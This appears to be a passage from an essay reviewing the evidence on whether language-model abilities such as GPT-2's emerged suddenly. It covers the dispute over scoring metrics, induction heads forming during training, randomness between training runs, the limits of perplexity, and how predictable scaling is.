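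Schaeffer and colleagues tested four versions of GPT-3 on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. For longer answers, accuracy rose sharply with model size. When they scored the same outputs by the number of changes needed to correct them, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They found that over 92 percent of the claimed sudden abilities on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under just two measures: whether the output exactly matched the right answer, and whether the model's top choice in a multiple-choice question was correct.

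GPT-2's factual answers may be another case. The largest model was 5.3 times as accurate as the smallest. If a typical answer had three tokens, accuracy per token would need to rise only 1.7-fold to produce that gain, from about 20 to 34 percent.

Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation and found it incomplete. On six BIG-Bench tasks, the cross-entropy of the right answer improved in small models whose task scores were still near chance, which fits the explanation. But many abilities that appeared suddenly involve choosing from a few options, not producing a long answer in which small errors can multiply. Multiplying errors can't explain those jumps, although scoring each choice as either right or wrong might.

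*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested that possibility by measuring the probability that models gave to the right choice on MMLU and a similar Chinese test. This measure has no cut-off, yet performance still began to improve only when the training loss fell below a certain level. As Barnett expected, the loss was a good guide to ability, but the relationship had the kind of bend that Branwen had warned about.

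Critics also question Schaeffer and colleagues' alternative measures. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that on a word-unscrambling task, the number of corrections was only weakly related to whether the answer was right. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) objects to the formula used to screen for jumps, which divides the total improvement by the typical change from one model to the next. Four models that scored 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent would get 8.5, below the cut-off, despite the jump from 20 to 90 percent.

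All-or-nothing scores also matter in practice, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong and a program with one wrong symbol may not run. Even if a model's chance of getting each token right rises smoothly, its usefulness for such tasks can rise steeply.

### Sudden changes during training

The clearest evidence of real jumps comes from researchers who followed individual models as they trained. Olsson and colleagues studied induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern, such as predicting "Rice" after "Tim" when "Tim Rice" appeared earlier in the text. This usually takes two layers. A head in the lower layer marks each token with the one before it, and when "Tim" appears again, a head in the upper layer attends to the token marked "Tim", which is "Rice".

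*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) reports that induction heads formed within a short window of training, at the same time as the models became better at using earlier text. The timing didn't match any scheduled change in the training settings, and the same thing happened with a different dataset. However, predictions got worse when a token was followed by something different from the last time it appeared. In a smaller controlled experiment, *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) found that the error dropped suddenly to almost zero as the heads formed.

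Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, measured the probability models assigned to the right token, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain their results. They used Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs at each size that differed in their random starting weights. On a task that required repeating a pattern, the probability of the right token stayed very low for much of training, then jumped between two saved versions of the model.

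To find the cause, they inserted the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after the jump into the model from just before it. This recovered most of the improvement. Larger models learned the patterns earlier on average and more reliably, but the timing could differ considerably between runs of the same size, and some of the smaller models never learned them.

These results support Branwen's idea that a smooth average can hide many sudden changes, but they don't show that one happened at GPT-2. The model learned the repetition task in all ten runs at 160 million parameters, so a model the size of GPT-1 could probably have learned it too. Each jump also happened while a single model was being trained, and most users only see the finished model.

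Randomness between training runs can make a gradual trend look like a jump. Suppose that 30 percent of runs at one size learn a skill and 90 percent do at a larger size. If a laboratory trains one model of each size, there is a 63 percent chance that the small one will lack the skill and the large one will have it. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found a similar split between successful and failed runs in small models trained on addition, including on a continuous measure of error. OpenAI reported one model at each of GPT-2's four sizes, so a sharp difference between two of them on a single skill could be partly luck.

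A transformer can also have too few layers to do a task at all. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that requires a minimum number of layers, however it is scored. The largest GPT-2 had four times as many layers as GPT-1, so it could have crossed a limit of this kind. But GPT-2's task scores generally improved gradually across its four sizes, which had 12, 24, 36 and 48 layers, so they don't show such an effect.

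### How perplexity can mislead

Even without a jump in ability, perplexity can be a poor measure of it, because averaging over many tokens can hide a few serious mistakes, as it does with the weak recall of recurrent networks. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves that such errors are unavoidable for a broad class of transformers. If one of these models can confidently copy some string at any length, there must be other long strings that it copies wrongly with almost the same perplexity. The proof concerns strings that grow without limit, so it doesn't establish how common such errors were within GPT-2's 1,024 tokens.

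Their second result applies to short texts too. Perplexity punishes a model for being confident when it is wrong. Take a question with two possible answers and a model that always gives its preferred answer a probability of c. If it is right in a fraction a of cases, then

log perplexity = −a × log c − (1 − a) × log(1 − c)

A model that is right 70 percent of the time with a confidence of 0.7 has a perplexity of 1.84, while one that is right 80 percent of the time with a confidence of 0.99 has a perplexity of 2.53. Lower perplexity is better, so the second model scores worse even though it is more accurate.

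In their experiments, this happened mainly when the test data differed from the training data. GPT-2's zero-shot tests also used text that differed from its training data, so its perplexity on them may understate how often its best guess was right. This could have contributed to its poor score on One Billion Word, though the benchmark's shuffled sentences and unusual formatting are simpler explanations.

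### Surprise and predictability

People can be surprised when a trend continues. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen wrote that GPT-2 had surprised everyone with its grasp of language, and that GPT-3 then surprised most people, including him, because the benefits of size did not run out. The reaction to GPT-2 is good evidence that few people expected its abilities, but only weak evidence that those abilities departed from a trend, since few people had been following one.

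Whether anyone could have predicted the abilities is a separate question from whether they jumped. In 2021 Barnett could not name anyone who had forecast GPT-2's behaviour at 1.5 billion parameters. He argued that this counts against the smooth view only if its supporters had made forecasts that turned out wrong, and he knew of none. One participant took the lack of forecasts as evidence that people could not have made them, because such predictions would have been very valuable and someone probably would have made them if they could.

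Later experience suggests that abilities are hard to predict even when the underlying progress is smooth. GPT-3's developers blamed its failure to tell word meanings apart on its architecture or training objective, and suggested a different design. PaLM later succeeded with more compute and a design similar to GPT-3's. Small forecasting errors can also compound over multiple tokens. If we expect a model to get each token right 80 percent of the time and the true figure is 85 percent, its accuracy on ten-token answers will be 20 percent instead of the 11 percent we predicted.

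Forecasts work better when they extrapolate scores on the task itself. In 2020 Branwen guessed from the GPT-3 curves that many benchmarks, such as the pronoun test WinoGrande, would be solved by the time models reached 10 trillion parameters. A forecaster in 2018 had much less data. The GPT-1 paper tracked zero-shot scores over the training of one transformer, not across models of different sizes. OpenAI's four GPT-2 models provided the first comparison across sizes for most of these tasks, and by then the abilities had already appeared.
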